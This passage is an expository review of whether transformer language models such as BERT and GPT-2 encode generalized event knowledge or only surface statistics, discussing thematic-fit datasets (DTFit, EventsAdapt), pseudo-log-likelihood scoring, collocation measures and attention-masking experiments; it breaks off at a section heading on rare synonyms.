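# Do transformer language models capture event knowledge or only surface statistics?

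## Event knowledge, surface statistics and how a model's preference is measured

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words in context. Most language models since 2018 have been transformers, a type of neural network. They usually give a higher probability to "The cop arrested the criminal", which people also find more plausible, than to "The criminal arrested the cop". Researchers disagree about what produces this match. From its training text, a model may have learned something like people's knowledge of ordinary events, including who arrests whom. It may also have learned how often each word form occurs, which ones appear close together, and in what order. Either kind of learning would be enough to produce the preference in this example.

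### What readers know about events

People who read "The barber cut the" expect hair to come next, while after "The lumberjack cut the" they expect a tree. The verb is the same, so the difference must come from combining it with knowledge of what barbers and lumberjacks do for a living. Pedinotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2021), in *Did the Cat Drink the Coffee?*, use this pair to illustrate generalized event knowledge, which is what people know about common kinds of events and their usual participants. This knowledge is generalized in that people have an abstract idea of what is typical, in addition to any memories of particular events, and can use it to easily judge combinations of participants that are new to them.

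Linguists describe the participants in an event by their roles. The agent does the action and the patient undergoes it; an event may also have an instrument, a place and a time. Thematic fit is how well a noun suits one of these roles for a given verb. For example, "cop" is a good agent for "arrest". Much of the earlier work on computer models rated nouns against the verb alone. But Vassallo, Chersoni and colleagues (2018), in *Event Knowledge in Sentence Processing*, point out that the best patient for "cut" also depends on the agent. If a government is doing the cutting, we expect taxes or spending rather than meat. Thematic fit in this sense is dynamic, because it changes as other roles are filled.

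McRae and Matsuki reviewed experiments on reading in *People Use Their Knowledge of Common Events to Understand Language* (2009). They concluded that single words activate event knowledge at once, and that combinations of words immediately narrow down what a reader expects next. They also concluded that syntax modifies those expectations, and that event knowledge can lead readers to expect a particular sentence structure.

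The experiments closest to the barber and lumberjack example are in *Effects of Event Knowledge in Processing Verbal Arguments* (2010), by Bicknell, Elman and colleagues. People read about a mechanic or a journalist who checked either the brakes or the spelling. Both nouns are good objects of "check". But when the combination was odd, such as a mechanic checking the spelling, people read the word after the object more slowly, and their brain activity already differed at the object. The measure of brain activity was the N400, a negative swing in electrical potential about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, which grows as the word becomes less expected. The researchers also ran norming studies to exclude a simpler account, in which "mechanic" calls up "brakes" directly and the verb contributes nothing. A similar account is a serious rival to event knowledge as an explanation of how language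 models behave.

Listeners behave similarly. Metusalem, Kutas and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Event Knowledge Activation During Online Language Comprehension*, describe an experiment in which Kamide, Altmann and Haywood tracked people's eyes as they heard that a man or a girl "will ride" something. A person can ride either a motorbike or a carousel, but before the noun arrived, listeners looked more often at a picture of the motorbike if the sentence was about the man and at the carousel if it was about the girl.

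Researchers agree that readers use event knowledge at some point, but how early it takes effect is less settled. *Effects of world knowledge on the prediction of upcoming verbs* (Vela-Candelas, Català and Demestre, 2022) describes an eye-tracking study by Warren and McConnell in which people read about a man who used a strainer to drain some spaghetti, a blow-dryer to dry it, or a photo to blackmail it. The first event is typical, the second unlikely (possible but rare), and the third impossible when read literally. Readers' first fixation on the noun was longer when the event was impossible, while the effect of unlikely events came somewhat later. Matsuki and colleagues, however, found an immediate effect with events that were only atypical, such as using shampoo to wash a car. Vela-Candelas and colleagues ran their own test in Spanish, with sentences about journalists and terrorists who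 interviewed or kidnapped someone. An atypical agent made no reliable difference to the first pass over the verb, but total reading time on it rose from 671 to 778 milliseconds.

Researchers have even disputed whether people's predictions rest on event knowledge. Chow and colleagues concluded from their experiments that predictions draw only on unstructured associations between words. Kim, Oines and Sikos (2015) argued instead that readers automatically activate structured knowledge about events and their participants.

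### Two explanations of a right answer

The models come in two kinds. A masked language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, learns to predict words hidden in a text from the words on both sides. An autoregressive language model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, learns to predict each word from only the words before it. Both kinds work on tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several. Both kinds are trained on text alone, about 13 gigabytes for BERT and 160 for RoBERTa, with no separate instruction about events.

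Suppose a transformer language model gives "hair" a higher probability than "tree" after "The barber cut the". The model's "preference" for "hair" means only that "hair" has the higher score. One explanation is event knowledge: the model has internal states that represent a kind of event and its usual participants, and the probability of "hair" follows from them. The other is surface statistics, the regularities of word forms that a model can exploit without representing the event. For instance, "cut" and "hair" are a collocation, meaning that they occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict.

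The event-knowledge and surface-statistics explanations differ in how far they take the model to have generalized from its training text, which matters for sentences unlike those in that text. Both involve statistics, because a model trained only on text has nothing else to learn from. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) note in *Event knowledge in large language models* that people too acquire part of their event knowledge from other people's descriptions. Unlike such a model, people also take part in events and watch them.

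If a combination of agent, verb and patient never appeared in the training text, a model with event knowledge should still rank the typical patient above the atypical one, because the new agent resembles agents the model has data on and does similar things. A model that relies on surface statistics has no record of the three words together, so it must use the parts that are familiar, most likely the verb and its most common objects, and the agent will make little difference to the ranking.

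A rare synonym is a second test. "The barber cut the tresses" describes nearly the same event as "The barber cut the hair", so event knowledge should carry over, while a surface record of "cut" and "hair" is of little use. The test is less clean than it looks, however. The probability of a noun depends both on how likely the thing is in that event and on how likely a writer is to choose that noun for it:

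$$P(\text{tresses} \mid \text{context}) \approx P(\text{hair as the thing cut} \mid \text{context}) \times P(\text{the word "tresses"} \mid \text{hair})$$

The second factor is small for any rare word. A model with perfect event knowledge would therefore still give "tresses" a low probability, and could score it below a common noun that fits the event less well. That ranking is evidence against event knowledge only if the difference in word frequency is too small to explain it.

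The third case is unusual word order. In "It was the hair that the barber cut", the barber is still the agent and the hair is still the patient. A model that uses event knowledge should therefore rank possible patients as before, while one that relies on surface statistics should show a weaker ranking because the familiar sequence of agent, verb and patient is gone. Here, too, a model could fail for another reason, since it might know what barbers cut but misinterpret the grammar of the sentence.

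The answer could be a matter of degree. A model could generalize well over common professions and poorly over rare ones, or have event knowledge that sometimes affects the score much less than frequency does.

Ordinary text is little help in telling event knowledge from surface statistics, because typical events tend to be described in familiar wording. Barbers often cut hair, for example, so writers often mention it. Pedinotti and colleagues raise the possibility that models do well on typical events only because they have memorized frequent sequences. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, give the example of "actor", which occurs more often with "award" than with "battle". A model might implicitly learn from this that actors are more likely to win awards, or only that the two words go together, and on most sentences nobody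 could tell which it had learned.

People tend to report what is new or unusual and leave the obvious unsaid. Because of this tendency, called reporting bias, how often text mentions an event does not always match how often the event happens. This mismatch is not enough to separate event knowledge from surface statistics, because a model has to learn about events from the same biased text. When it makes an error on an underreported event, it may have learned something false about the event, or it may be relying on word frequency. Researchers have therefore had to construct their own test sentences.

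### Three ways to score a word or a sentence

The simplest score is the probability of one hidden word:

$$\text{score}(w) = P(w \mid \text{the visible context})$$

Pedinotti and colleagues took sentences such as "The tailor sewed the dress," hid the last noun, and measured the probability the model assigned to "dress" and to the atypical "wound". An autoregressive model can't score an agent at the start of a sentence this way, because no words precede it. The researchers dropped items whose nouns were missing from the models' vocabularies, which left 31 of 100 items in their test of instruments.

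A whole sentence needs a sum. For an autoregressive model, one takes the logarithm of each token's probability given the tokens before it, and adds these up:

$$\text{LL}(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

This is exactly the log probability of the sentence under the model, by the chain rule of probability. Log probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean the model gives the sentence a higher probability.

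Masked models have no such direct route, because they predict each word from both sides. The usual substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which Salazar, Liang and colleagues, in *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019), studied as a general method of scoring. One makes a copy of the sentence for every token, hides that token in its copy, and adds up the log probabilities of the hidden tokens:

$$\text{PLL}(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid \text{all other tokens of } S)$$

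A masked model's total is called a pseudo-log-likelihood because the model predicts each word from all the others, so the word probabilities do not generally multiply to the probability of the sentence. These totals are useful for comparing two sentences under one model, but they are on a different scale from an autoregressive model's totals.

A three-word sentence with invented probabilities shows the arithmetic, using natural logarithms and leaving out the full stop.

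| Sentence and score | First word | Second word | Third word | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cops arrest thieves", autoregressive | 0.001 (−6.91) | 0.02 (−3.91) | 0.05 (−3.00) | −13.82 |
| "Thieves arrest cops", autoregressive | 0.002 (−6.21) | 0.001 (−6.91) | 0.01 (−4.61) | −17.73 |
| "Cops arrest thieves", masked | 0.2 (−1.61) | 0.1 (−2.30) | 0.05 (−3.00) | −6.91 |

The autoregressive model scores the typical sentence 3.91 higher than the odd one, which makes it about 50 times as probable. The odd sentence scores 0.7 higher on the first word, because "thieves" is the more likely opening word in this example, but the rest of the typical sentence more than makes up the difference. The masked model's total is much closer to zero than the autoregressive total for the same sentence, because "cops" is easy to predict when the model is also given "arrest thieves".

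Now suppose the masked model's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, splits "thieves" into "thie" and "ves". Each piece is easy to predict when the other is visible, so the model might give "thie" a probability of 0.9 and "ves" 0.95. Together they contribute −0.16 to the sentence's score, where the whole word contributed −3.00. The score rises from −6.91 to −4.07, although the model's knowledge about cops hasn't changed.

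Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, identified this fault in real scores. BERT's tokenizer cuts "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and each piece is easy to guess from the other two even when a souvenir is a surprise in the sentence. Their remedy is to hide, along with the target piece, every later piece of the same word:

$$\text{PLL}_{\text{l2r}}(S) = \sum_{w} \sum_{t=1}^{|w|} \log P(w_t \mid S \text{ without } w_t, \ldots, w_{|w|})$$

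Here $w$ runs over the words of the sentence, $|w|$ is the number of pieces in a word, and "l2r" stands for left to right. In the invented example, the model now predicts "thie" from "Cops arrest" alone, with probability 0.05, and then "ves" with "thie" visible, with probability 0.95. The word contributes −3.05 to the sentence's score, which returns to −6.96. Kauf and Ivanova also tried hiding all the pieces of a word at once, but that penalized split words too heavily.

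The fault matters for work on events. In EventsAdapt, one of the two main test sets, BERT's tokenizer splits 19.6 percent of the words, and the tokenizers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 split 40.3 percent. Under the original method, sentences in this set with more tokens tended to get higher probabilities, when one would expect lower ones. The correction restored the expected relation. The choice of method mattered less on BLiMP, a large grammar benchmark of nearly identical sentence pairs, where the smaller version of RoBERTa went from 85.4 to 86.7 percent. Results for masked models that use the older scores may be affected by this error wherever the test contains many rare words.

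Researchers then report one of two figures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of sentence pairs in which the more plausible sentence gets the higher score, so guessing yields 50 percent. Correlation compares the scores of all the sentences with people's ratings. This is a harder test because differences between unrelated sentences also count. Researchers can instead ask a model directly whether a sentence is plausible, but Kauf and colleagues found in 2024 that this was less reliable than using log probabilities.

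### Substitution pairs: DTFit

Sentence pairs are useful because they hold some features constant. In a substitution pair, the two sentences differ in one word, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". DTFit (Dynamic Thematic Fit) consists of such pairs.

Vassallo and colleagues started from captions people had written for photographs, reasoning that these describe typical scenes. They picked 329 combinations of verb and patient from the captions, supplied a typical agent for each, and then replaced the patient to make an atypical version. For example, a mason builds a house in the typical version and a snowman in the atypical one. Groups of 20 native English speakers rated how common each event was, from 1 to 7. The researchers also collected ratings of the agent and verb without a patient, to check that the patient was what made the event seem odd. The published set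 had 656 triples of agent, verb and patient, plus 100 items for instruments and 100 for locations. Pedinotti and colleagues used five versions, one for each role.

| Role that varies | Typical event | Atypical replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | A tailor sews a dress | a wound |
| Agent | A painter mixes paint | a cook |
| Location | A sailor mops the deck on a boat | in a theatre |
| Instrument | A cook cleans fish with a knife | with a sponge |
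| Time | A cat chases a bird during hunting | during a marriage |

The first two rows are harder than the rest. People do sew wounds, so a model can't exclude "wound" from the verb alone. The word is odd only because the subject is a tailor. In the other three versions, the atypical noun is usually unrelated to the rest of the event, as with the theatre and the sailor's deck, so a model could succeed by detecting that the noun is off topic.

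What a substitution leaves uncontrolled is the frequency of the word that changes. Any conditional log probability divides into two parts:

$$\log P(w \mid c) = \log P(w) + \log \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

The first part is how common the word $w$ is in general, and the second is how much the context $c$ raises or lowers its probability. For an autoregressive model, "The actor won the" contributes the same amount to both sentences and drops out of the comparison. The difference that remains (again leaving out the full stop) is

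$$[\log P(\text{award}) - \log P(\text{battle})] + [\text{association of "award"} - \text{association of "battle"}]$$

where "association" is the second part of the division, with "The actor won the" as the context. Only the second bracket could reflect anything about actors. If "battle" is the commoner word, a model may choose it despite a context that favors "award", and if "award" is commoner the model gets credit it hasn't earned. Pedinotti and colleagues checked how much this could explain by blocking the models' access to the rest of the sentence. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.1 or less with human ratings, so frequency by itself does not reproduce the pattern of typicality in DTFit. It can still tip individual pairs. Split words cause trouble in the same place, since the tokenizer may divide one of the two nouns and leave the other whole.

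### Swapped pairs: EventsAdapt

The other way to build a pair is to keep every word but swap the agent and the patient. EventsAdapt, which Kauf and colleagues adapted from materials for an earlier neuroscience study, has 391 items of this type. In 128 of them, a living agent acts on an inanimate object, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", and the swapped version is usually impossible. Another 129 have two living participants, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", and the swapped version is usually just unlikely.

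The same division applies to a swapped pair. Both sentences contain the same words, so the sum of $\log P(w)$ is the same for each and general word frequency cancels. The association terms do not cancel, because each word now follows different words. "Bought" follows "laptop" instead of "teacher", and a model may have learned a strong association for "teacher bought" and none for "laptop bought". A swap therefore removes frequency and the sentence's general topic from the comparison but leaves every statistic that depends on order. Split words are less of a worry, because each one appears in both versions and any inflation is about equal. Under the uncorrected score, however, a word whose pieces are easy to predict from one another contributes almost nothing to the comparison.

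To control for word position, the set also includes each item in the passive, as in "The laptop was bought by the teacher", which reverses the order of the nouns but keeps their roles. A model that simply favored "teacher" as the first noun would score better on the active pair and worse on the passive one. In another 134 items, such as one about a cheerleader kissing a quarterback, either participant could plausibly be the agent. Neither version is the right answer, so a large difference between their scores would show how much word position can matter when plausibility doesn't favor either version. To control for wording, 249 of the 391 items belong to pairs with closely related vocabulary. For example, the item about the teacher and the laptop is paired with "The instructor purchased the computer".

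For human ratings, Kauf and colleagues recruited 966 people online and kept the data of 658, with at least 18 ratings per sentence. Raters again used a scale from 1 to 7, but the question differed slightly from DTFit's. It asked how plausible each sentence was, meaning how likely it was to occur in the real world. The researchers excluded anyone whose ratings of plausible and implausible sentences about people and things differed by less than one point. This is a sensible way to catch careless raters, but it also helps guarantee near-perfect human performance on those pairs, and comparisons between models and people there should allow for this.

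The two groups of swapped pairs differ both in whether animacy identifies the plausible version and in how much the two versions differ in plausibility. For the teacher and the laptop, a model needs only the crude rule that living things do the buying. That rule doesn't help with the nanny and the boy, who are both alive. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference, people's plausibility ratings of the two versions differed by 0.78 on average in the first group and 0.38 in the second. If a model does worse on the second group, the cause might therefore be the missing animacy cue or the smaller difference in plausibility. DTFit partly avoids this problem. The actor is alive and the award and the battle are both inanimate, so animacy doesn't indicate which event is more typical.

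## Collocations: does the model combine the agent with the verb?

To choose between "dress" and "wound" after "The tailor sewed the", a model should take the tailor into account. A cheaper way to fill the gap is to pick the noun that most often appears as the object of the verb. A model that takes this shortcut replaces the probability it should estimate with a simpler one:

$$P(\text{object} \mid \text{agent, verb}) \approx P(\text{object} \mid \text{verb})$$

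A model that relied on the verb alone would predict that barbers and lumberjacks cut the same things. It would still do fairly well on ordinary text, because a verb's most common object is often the right one for the agent. It should make errors when a noun is strongly associated with the verb but doesn't fit the agent. To find such nouns, researchers need a measure of how strongly two words are associated.

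### Measuring a collocation

Raw counts are a poor measure, because a noun such as "thing" is the object of a great many verbs. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It compares how often a verb $v$ and an object $o$ occur together with how often they would do so if writers paired words at random:

$$\text{PMI}(v, o) = \log \frac{P(v, o)}{P(v)\,P(o)}$$

A value of zero means that the two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and a positive value means more often. Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by $f(v, o)$, the number of times the combination occurs:

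$$\text{LMI}(v, o) = f(v, o) \times \text{PMI}(v, o)$$

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000,000 verb-object pairs, and the verb is "drink" in 2,000 of them. A noun that is the object in 1,500 pairs would then be expected to occur with "drink" 3 times by chance. The table applies this to four nouns, including "kvass", a drink made from fermented bread. The counts are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

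| Object | Times as object of any verb | Times as object of "drink" | Expected by chance | PMI | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 1,500 | 300 | 3 | 4.61 | 1,382 |
| milk | 2,000 | 120 | 4 | 3.40 | 408 |
| kvass | 2 | 2 | 0.004 | 6.21 | 12 |
| thing | 20,000 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

PMI ranks "kvass" first based on two sentences. Any noun that occurs only with "drink" would get the same 6.21, whether it occurred once or five hundred times. LMI ranks "coffee" first because it also accounts for how often the words occur together, and it still gives "thing" a zero. A high LMI therefore marks combinations that are both frequent and informative. A language model has the most opportunity to learn these combinations because they recur throughout its training text.

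In this corpus, coffee makes up 15 percent of the objects of "drink" and milk 6 percent. A model that predicted the object from the verb alone would therefore assign a higher probability to coffee than to milk for every agent, including a cat.

### A comparison model that combines agent and verb by design

*A Structured Distributional Model of Sentence Meaning and Processing* (Chersoni, Santus and colleagues, 2019) presents SDM, a model with an explicit procedure for combining an agent with a verb. Pedinotti and colleagues used SDM as the standard for judging transformers.

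SDM starts from a graph of events. A parser, a program that works out the grammar of sentences, goes through a large collection of text and records which words occur together and in what grammatical relation. Subjects roughly stand in for agents, and direct objects for patients. Each word in the graph has a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar contexts. Each connection has a weight showing how strongly the words are associated.

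For these weights, Chersoni and colleagues used LMI with a further correction for rare words. They raised the count of one of the two words to the power 0.75 before turning it into a probability, which treats a rare word as somewhat more common than it is. This correction alone, applied to the objects in the invented corpus, would lower the PMI of kvass to just below that of coffee.

SDM then uses the graph to update its predictions as it processes a sentence. In an example from the paper, SDM predicts objects such as book, research and beer after "The student". After "drinks", it retrieves the usual objects of drinking, such as tea, coffee and beer, and moves those most similar to the average vector of the objects predicted from "student" up the list. The average vector of the top-ranked items then represents the expected patient of a student's drinking. The original version of SDM retrieved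 50 associates for each word and averaged the top 20.

To score a candidate noun $f$, Pedinotti and colleagues used the formula

$$\text{score}(f) = \frac{\cos(\vec{f}, \overrightarrow{LC}) + \cos(\vec{f}, \overrightarrow{AC})}{2}$$

The cosine measures how similar two vectors are and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. $\overrightarrow{LC}$ (for "linguistic conditions") is the sum of the vectors of the other words, here "student" and "drink". $\overrightarrow{AC}$ (for "active context") is the expected patient that the graph supplies. If the graph has no information about the words, SDM uses only the first cosine.

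Only the second cosine depends on roles. The first would be the same if the student and the drinking swapped places in the sentence, so it mostly measures whether the noun belongs to the same topic. It is unclear how much the second cosine adds. Chersoni and colleagues also had SDM match nouns to definitions, such as "telescope" to "device that detects planets". With one common type of word vector, adding event expectations to the plain sum of vectors raised the score from 0.50 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

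### Results on DTFit

As far as they knew, Pedinotti and colleagues were the first to test transformers on thematic fit that depends on the other participants as well as the verb. They ran four models from 2018 and 2019 (BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and GPT-2 medium) on the five versions of DTFit. The last three models are similar in size, so differences between them are easier to attribute to the type of model or the training text. The table shows the rank correlation between each model's scores and human ratings of typicality. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put all the events in the same order.

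| Role that varies | Pairs tested | SDM | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 105 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.64 | – |
| Patient | 323 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Instrument | 31 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Time | 89 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Location | 115 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

These correlations are all far above the 0.1 or less that the researchers obtained when they blocked the rest of the sentence. The transformers generally did a little better than SDM, except on instruments. Their lead was statistically significant only for locations, where the atypical noun is usually off topic. For patients, where the answer depends on the agent, SDM came close to RoBERTa-large although it drew on far less text: Wikipedia, a British web corpus and the British National Corpus.

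Pedinotti and colleagues also measured pairwise accuracy for the two harder roles. For patients, SDM and RoBERTa-large chose the typical event in 91 percent of pairs, GPT-2 in 90, BERT-large in 89 and BERT-base in 85. For agents, where the model fills the first gap in a sentence such as "The [blank] mixed the paint", SDM and RoBERTa-large reached 89 percent, BERT-large 83 and BERT-base 77.

These accuracies are not conclusive evidence that the models combine the agent with the verb. DTFit's atypical patients are plausible objects of the verb, but the dataset doesn't match the two nouns in each pair for how strongly they are associated with it. People build both houses and snowmen, but "build a house" is surely the more common phrase, so a model could choose "house" without knowing that the builder is a mason. The no-context baseline doesn't rule this out, because it hides the verb together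 with the agent. Measuring the agent's contribution would require hiding only the agent and seeing how far accuracy falls.

### The errors of BERT-base

BERT-base was right on 85 percent of 323 patient pairs, so it was wrong on about 48. Pedinotti and colleagues list five examples, with the human rating of each event (from 1 to 7) and the log probability BERT-base gave the noun.

| Agent and verb | Typical patient | Rating | Log probability | Atypical patient | Rating | Log probability |
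|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mason, mix | cement | 6.65 | −8.41 | soup | 1.95 | −5.54 |
| climber, climb | rock | 6.8 | −5.29 | staircase | 5.6 | −4.05 |
| blacksmith, pour | metal | 6.5 | −4.03 | wine | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| chemist, pour | compound | 6.25 | −8.4 | juice | 2.75 | −5.18 |
| cat, drink | milk | 5.6 | −2.89 | coffee | 1.45 | −3.65 |

If these are natural logarithms, BERT-base gave soup about 18 times the probability of cement for the mason, and wine about 11 times the probability of metal for the blacksmith. Wine alone received a fifth of the total probability. Pedinotti and colleagues interpret these errors as a preference for the verb's frequent objects, which is what one would expect if the model had learned what people pour but its predictions depended little on who is pouring.

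The cat example, which gave the paper its title, does not fit the list of errors. According to the printed numbers, BERT-base gave milk about twice the probability of coffee, in agreement with the human raters. Either the two values are switched or the pair was never an error. This matters because Pedinotti and colleagues name the cat as a case where the model chose an event unlikely to happen in the real world. They concede that other choices are less strange, since a chemist may well pour juice. The climber's staircase, rated 5.6, is hardly a mistake about events.

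Two of the remaining errors, the mason's soup and the blacksmith's wine, are still striking, but their cause is uncertain. BERT-base could have preferred these nouns because they go with the verbs or because they are common words in general. The choices may also reflect the training text accurately, since it included a collection of books, and blacksmiths in novels may pour wine more often than metal. A list of errors also doesn't show how often the same preference for common objects led BERT-base to the right answer.

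### Thirty-one pairs with a tempting wrong answer

Pedinotti and colleagues therefore built a test in which the wrong answer is a noun that often occurs with the verb. They took 31 patient pairs from DTFit, kept the typical noun, and replaced the atypical one with a noun that had one of the highest LMI scores for the verb but made the whole event odd. For example, the choice after "The terrorist released the" was between "hostage" and "album", and after "The soldier heard the" it was between "command" and "case".

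The researchers calculated LMI from a 2018 copy of the English Wikipedia. The only transformers they tested were the two BERT models, because Wikipedia makes up a considerable part of BERT's training text. The same counts would have reflected the training text of RoBERTa or GPT-2 much less accurately.

| Model | Errors out of 31 | Accuracy | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 9 | 71% | 53–84% |
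| BERT-large | 6 | 81% | 64–91% |
| SDM | 14 | 55% | 38–71% |

The intervals, calculated here with Wilson's method for proportions, are wide. A model guessing at random would make 9 or fewer errors about 1.5 percent of the time, and 6 or fewer about once in 2,300 attempts. Both BERT models are therefore very likely better than chance on pairs of this kind. Guessing would often produce a result like SDM's. The two BERT models differ by three pairs, which is too few to conclude that the larger model resists collocations better. Even the five-pair gap between BERT-base and SDM could be due to chance.

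Chance (50 percent) is also too high a baseline for a model that relies entirely on the shortcut, because the wrong nouns were chosen to mislead it. If each wrong noun really was more strongly associated with the verb than the right one, such a model would fail on every pair. BERT-base got 22 pairs right. Its errors also tended to be mild, such as a smuggler selling property rather than a weapon, or a soldier throwing a ball rather than a bomb. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that BERT ignores the agent.

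Pedinotti and colleagues think SDM's poor result is probably due to gaps in its graph, which includes only events that occurred at least 30 times in the source text. Although SDM is designed to combine the agent with the verb, it builds its expected patient from the verb's strongest associates alone if the graph has no event in which the agent occurs with a direct object. A transformer could do the same with rare agents, but 31 pairs are too few to look for this pattern.

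The paper's abstract lists collocations among the surface features on which the models' predictions "often depend", which is a stronger claim than this test supports. The test's heading makes the weaker claim that the models seem to prefer frequent collocations, "but only when they are plausible". More of the paper's evidence for reliance on surface statistics comes from its experiments with rare synonyms and reordered sentences.

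### Using the agent without combining it with the verb

Success on the 31 pairs shows that the agent affects the score, which is less than showing that the model combines it with the verb. "Terrorist" and "hostage" often appear in the same text, whatever the verb between them. A model could simply add up two separate associations:

$$\text{score}(o) = A(o, \text{verb}) + A(o, \text{agent})$$

$A$ is the strength of the association between two words. "Released" would raise the score of "album", and "terrorist" would raise the score of "hostage". The right answer, "hostage", would score higher whenever its association with "terrorist" was strong enough. Bicknell and colleagues had to rule out a similar explanation for human readers.

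Adding and combining lead to different predictions when the verb changes. Under the additive formula, replacing the terrorist with a singer shifts the balance between "hostage" and "album" by the amount

$$[A(\text{album}, \text{singer}) - A(\text{hostage}, \text{singer})] - [A(\text{album}, \text{terrorist}) - A(\text{hostage}, \text{terrorist})]$$

The verb does not appear in this expression, so the shift must be the same after "released" as after "photographed". In a model with event knowledge, the size of the shift should depend on the verb, because what an agent typically acts on depends on what the agent is doing. Testing this would require combining several agents with several verbs and scoring the same objects after each combination. Neither DTFit nor the 31 pairs do this systematically, because the two sentences in a pair always have the same verb and differ in only one other word.

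### Hiding words from the model

Researchers can also test which words a model uses by blocking attention to some of them and seeing how the probability of the missing word changes. Attention is the mechanism by which each position in the sentence takes in information from the others when a transformer computes its prediction.

Metheniti, Van de Cruys and Hathout (2020) tested BERT-base in *How Relevant Are Selectional Preferences for Transformer-based Language Models?* They started from a collection of about 10,000 word pairs, such as "tell" and "story", for which people had rated how plausible one word is as a subject, object or modifier of the other. They searched a British web corpus for short sentences containing the pairs and checked the results by hand, which left 145,163 sentences, such as "the film tells the story of that trial". They hid the dependent word ("story") and recorded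 the probability BERT gave it under four conditions.

The table gives the correlations between these probabilities and the human ratings for three of the five kinds of pair. The measure is Kendall's tau, which is the share of two-item comparisons where the probabilities and the ratings give the same order, minus the share where they give opposite orders. The head word is the verb in the first two columns and the noun in the third.

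| Words that BERT could use | Verb and subject | Verb and object | Noun and adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| All but the head word | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Head word only | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| No words | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

For objects, hiding the verb removed most of the correlation, so BERT clearly uses the verb. Hiding everything except the verb raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.27. The human raters had judged each pair of words without a sentence. A model that took full account of the film and the trial should depart from those ratings, because a noun that suits "tell" in general may suit this sentence very well or not at all. The lower correlation with the whole sentence is therefore a sign that the other words also affect BERT's choice, although it doesn't show whether they improve it.

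The correlations are low in every condition, partly because of the data. About half of the rated word pairs did not appear in the corpus, many of them implausible. The remaining pairs were mostly plausible, with an average rating of 7.39 out of 10 for verbs and objects, and correlations tend to be low when the ratings hardly vary. The figures in the table also come from averaging over word pairs. When Metheniti and colleagues weighted each sentence equally, so that frequent pairs dominated, the correlation for objects was 0.05 both with the whole sentence and with the verb alone.

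The results varied a good deal from verb to verb. People rated "customer" as a slightly more plausible match for "blame" than "management" (6.75 against 6.25), but BERT gave "customer" a very low probability and "management" a reasonable one. This may be because people write less often about blaming customers.

Cho, Chersoni and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Influence of Verb Aspect on the Activation of Typical Event*, used the same technique on locations. Their main test used 32 items from an earlier experiment on human readers, such as "The boy was fishing at the lake" and the less typical "The boy was fishing at the swamp". BERT-base gave typical locations reliably higher probabilities, and still did when the researchers blocked every word except the verb phrase "was fishing".

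The verb is enough for this test, which is unsurprising because a boy fishes in much the same places as anyone else. This may explain why the transformers had their highest DTFit correlations on locations, because the verb, or the verb and its object, may often be enough to identify the place. A high score for locations is therefore weak evidence that a model combines the agent with the verb.

Blocking the other words also made word frequency more important. With the whole sentence visible, the correlation between a location's frequency and its surprisal (the negative log probability) was −0.04, close to zero. With only the verb phrase visible it was −0.28, so more common words tended to have somewhat lower surprisal. BERT preferred the less typical location both with and without the other words in only four items. In three of these it chose a more general and more common noun, such as "street"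 over "hill" for a boy on a toboggan. Words such as "the boy" and "the" seem to give the model little information about where people fish, but it depended more on frequency without them.

Cho and colleagues were mainly interested in the form of the verb. In the original experiment, atypical locations produced a larger N400 in readers only when the verb described the event as ongoing ("was fishing"), and made no significant difference when the event was complete ("had fished"). BERT's preference for typical locations did not depend on the verb form in this way. It had information about where events happen but did not apply it under the same conditions as readers.

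Blocking attention may change BERT's scores partly because the input is unfamiliar. BERT learned from text in which most of the words were visible, so a sentence reduced to a verb and a gap is unlike anything in its training. Replacing the agent with a neutral word such as "someone" would avoid this problem and show more directly how much "tailor" or "mason" adds.

### Counting what the model has read

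None of these experiments establishes whether the tested combinations appeared in the model's training data. Pedinotti and colleagues counted verb-object pairs in Wikipedia to choose their distractor nouns, but they did not report how often the full combinations of agent, verb and patient occurred. BERT may assign "hostage" a high probability after "The terrorist released the" because its training data contained many sentences about terrorists releasing hostages. In that case the whole phrase would be the collocation, and the model would get the right answer without generalizing.

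If a model's developers have published its training text, researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by counting how often each full combination appears in it. They could then compare the model's accuracy on combinations that occur often, rarely and never. If accuracy stayed high on those that never occur, memorized phrases could not explain it. The count would have to include paraphrases, since "two hostages were freed by the terrorists" describes the same event with a different verb and the participants in a different order. A search for the three original words in sequence would miss that sentence and wrongly classify the event as new to the model.

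## Word frequency and rare synonyms

Event knowledge should carry over when a synonym replaces a word, as when "The terrorist released the hostage" becomes "The terrorist released the captive", or "hair" becomes "tresses". But a rare word lowers a sentence's probability for reasons unrelated to the event, so results with rare words are easy to misread.

### How a common misfit can outscore a rare good fit

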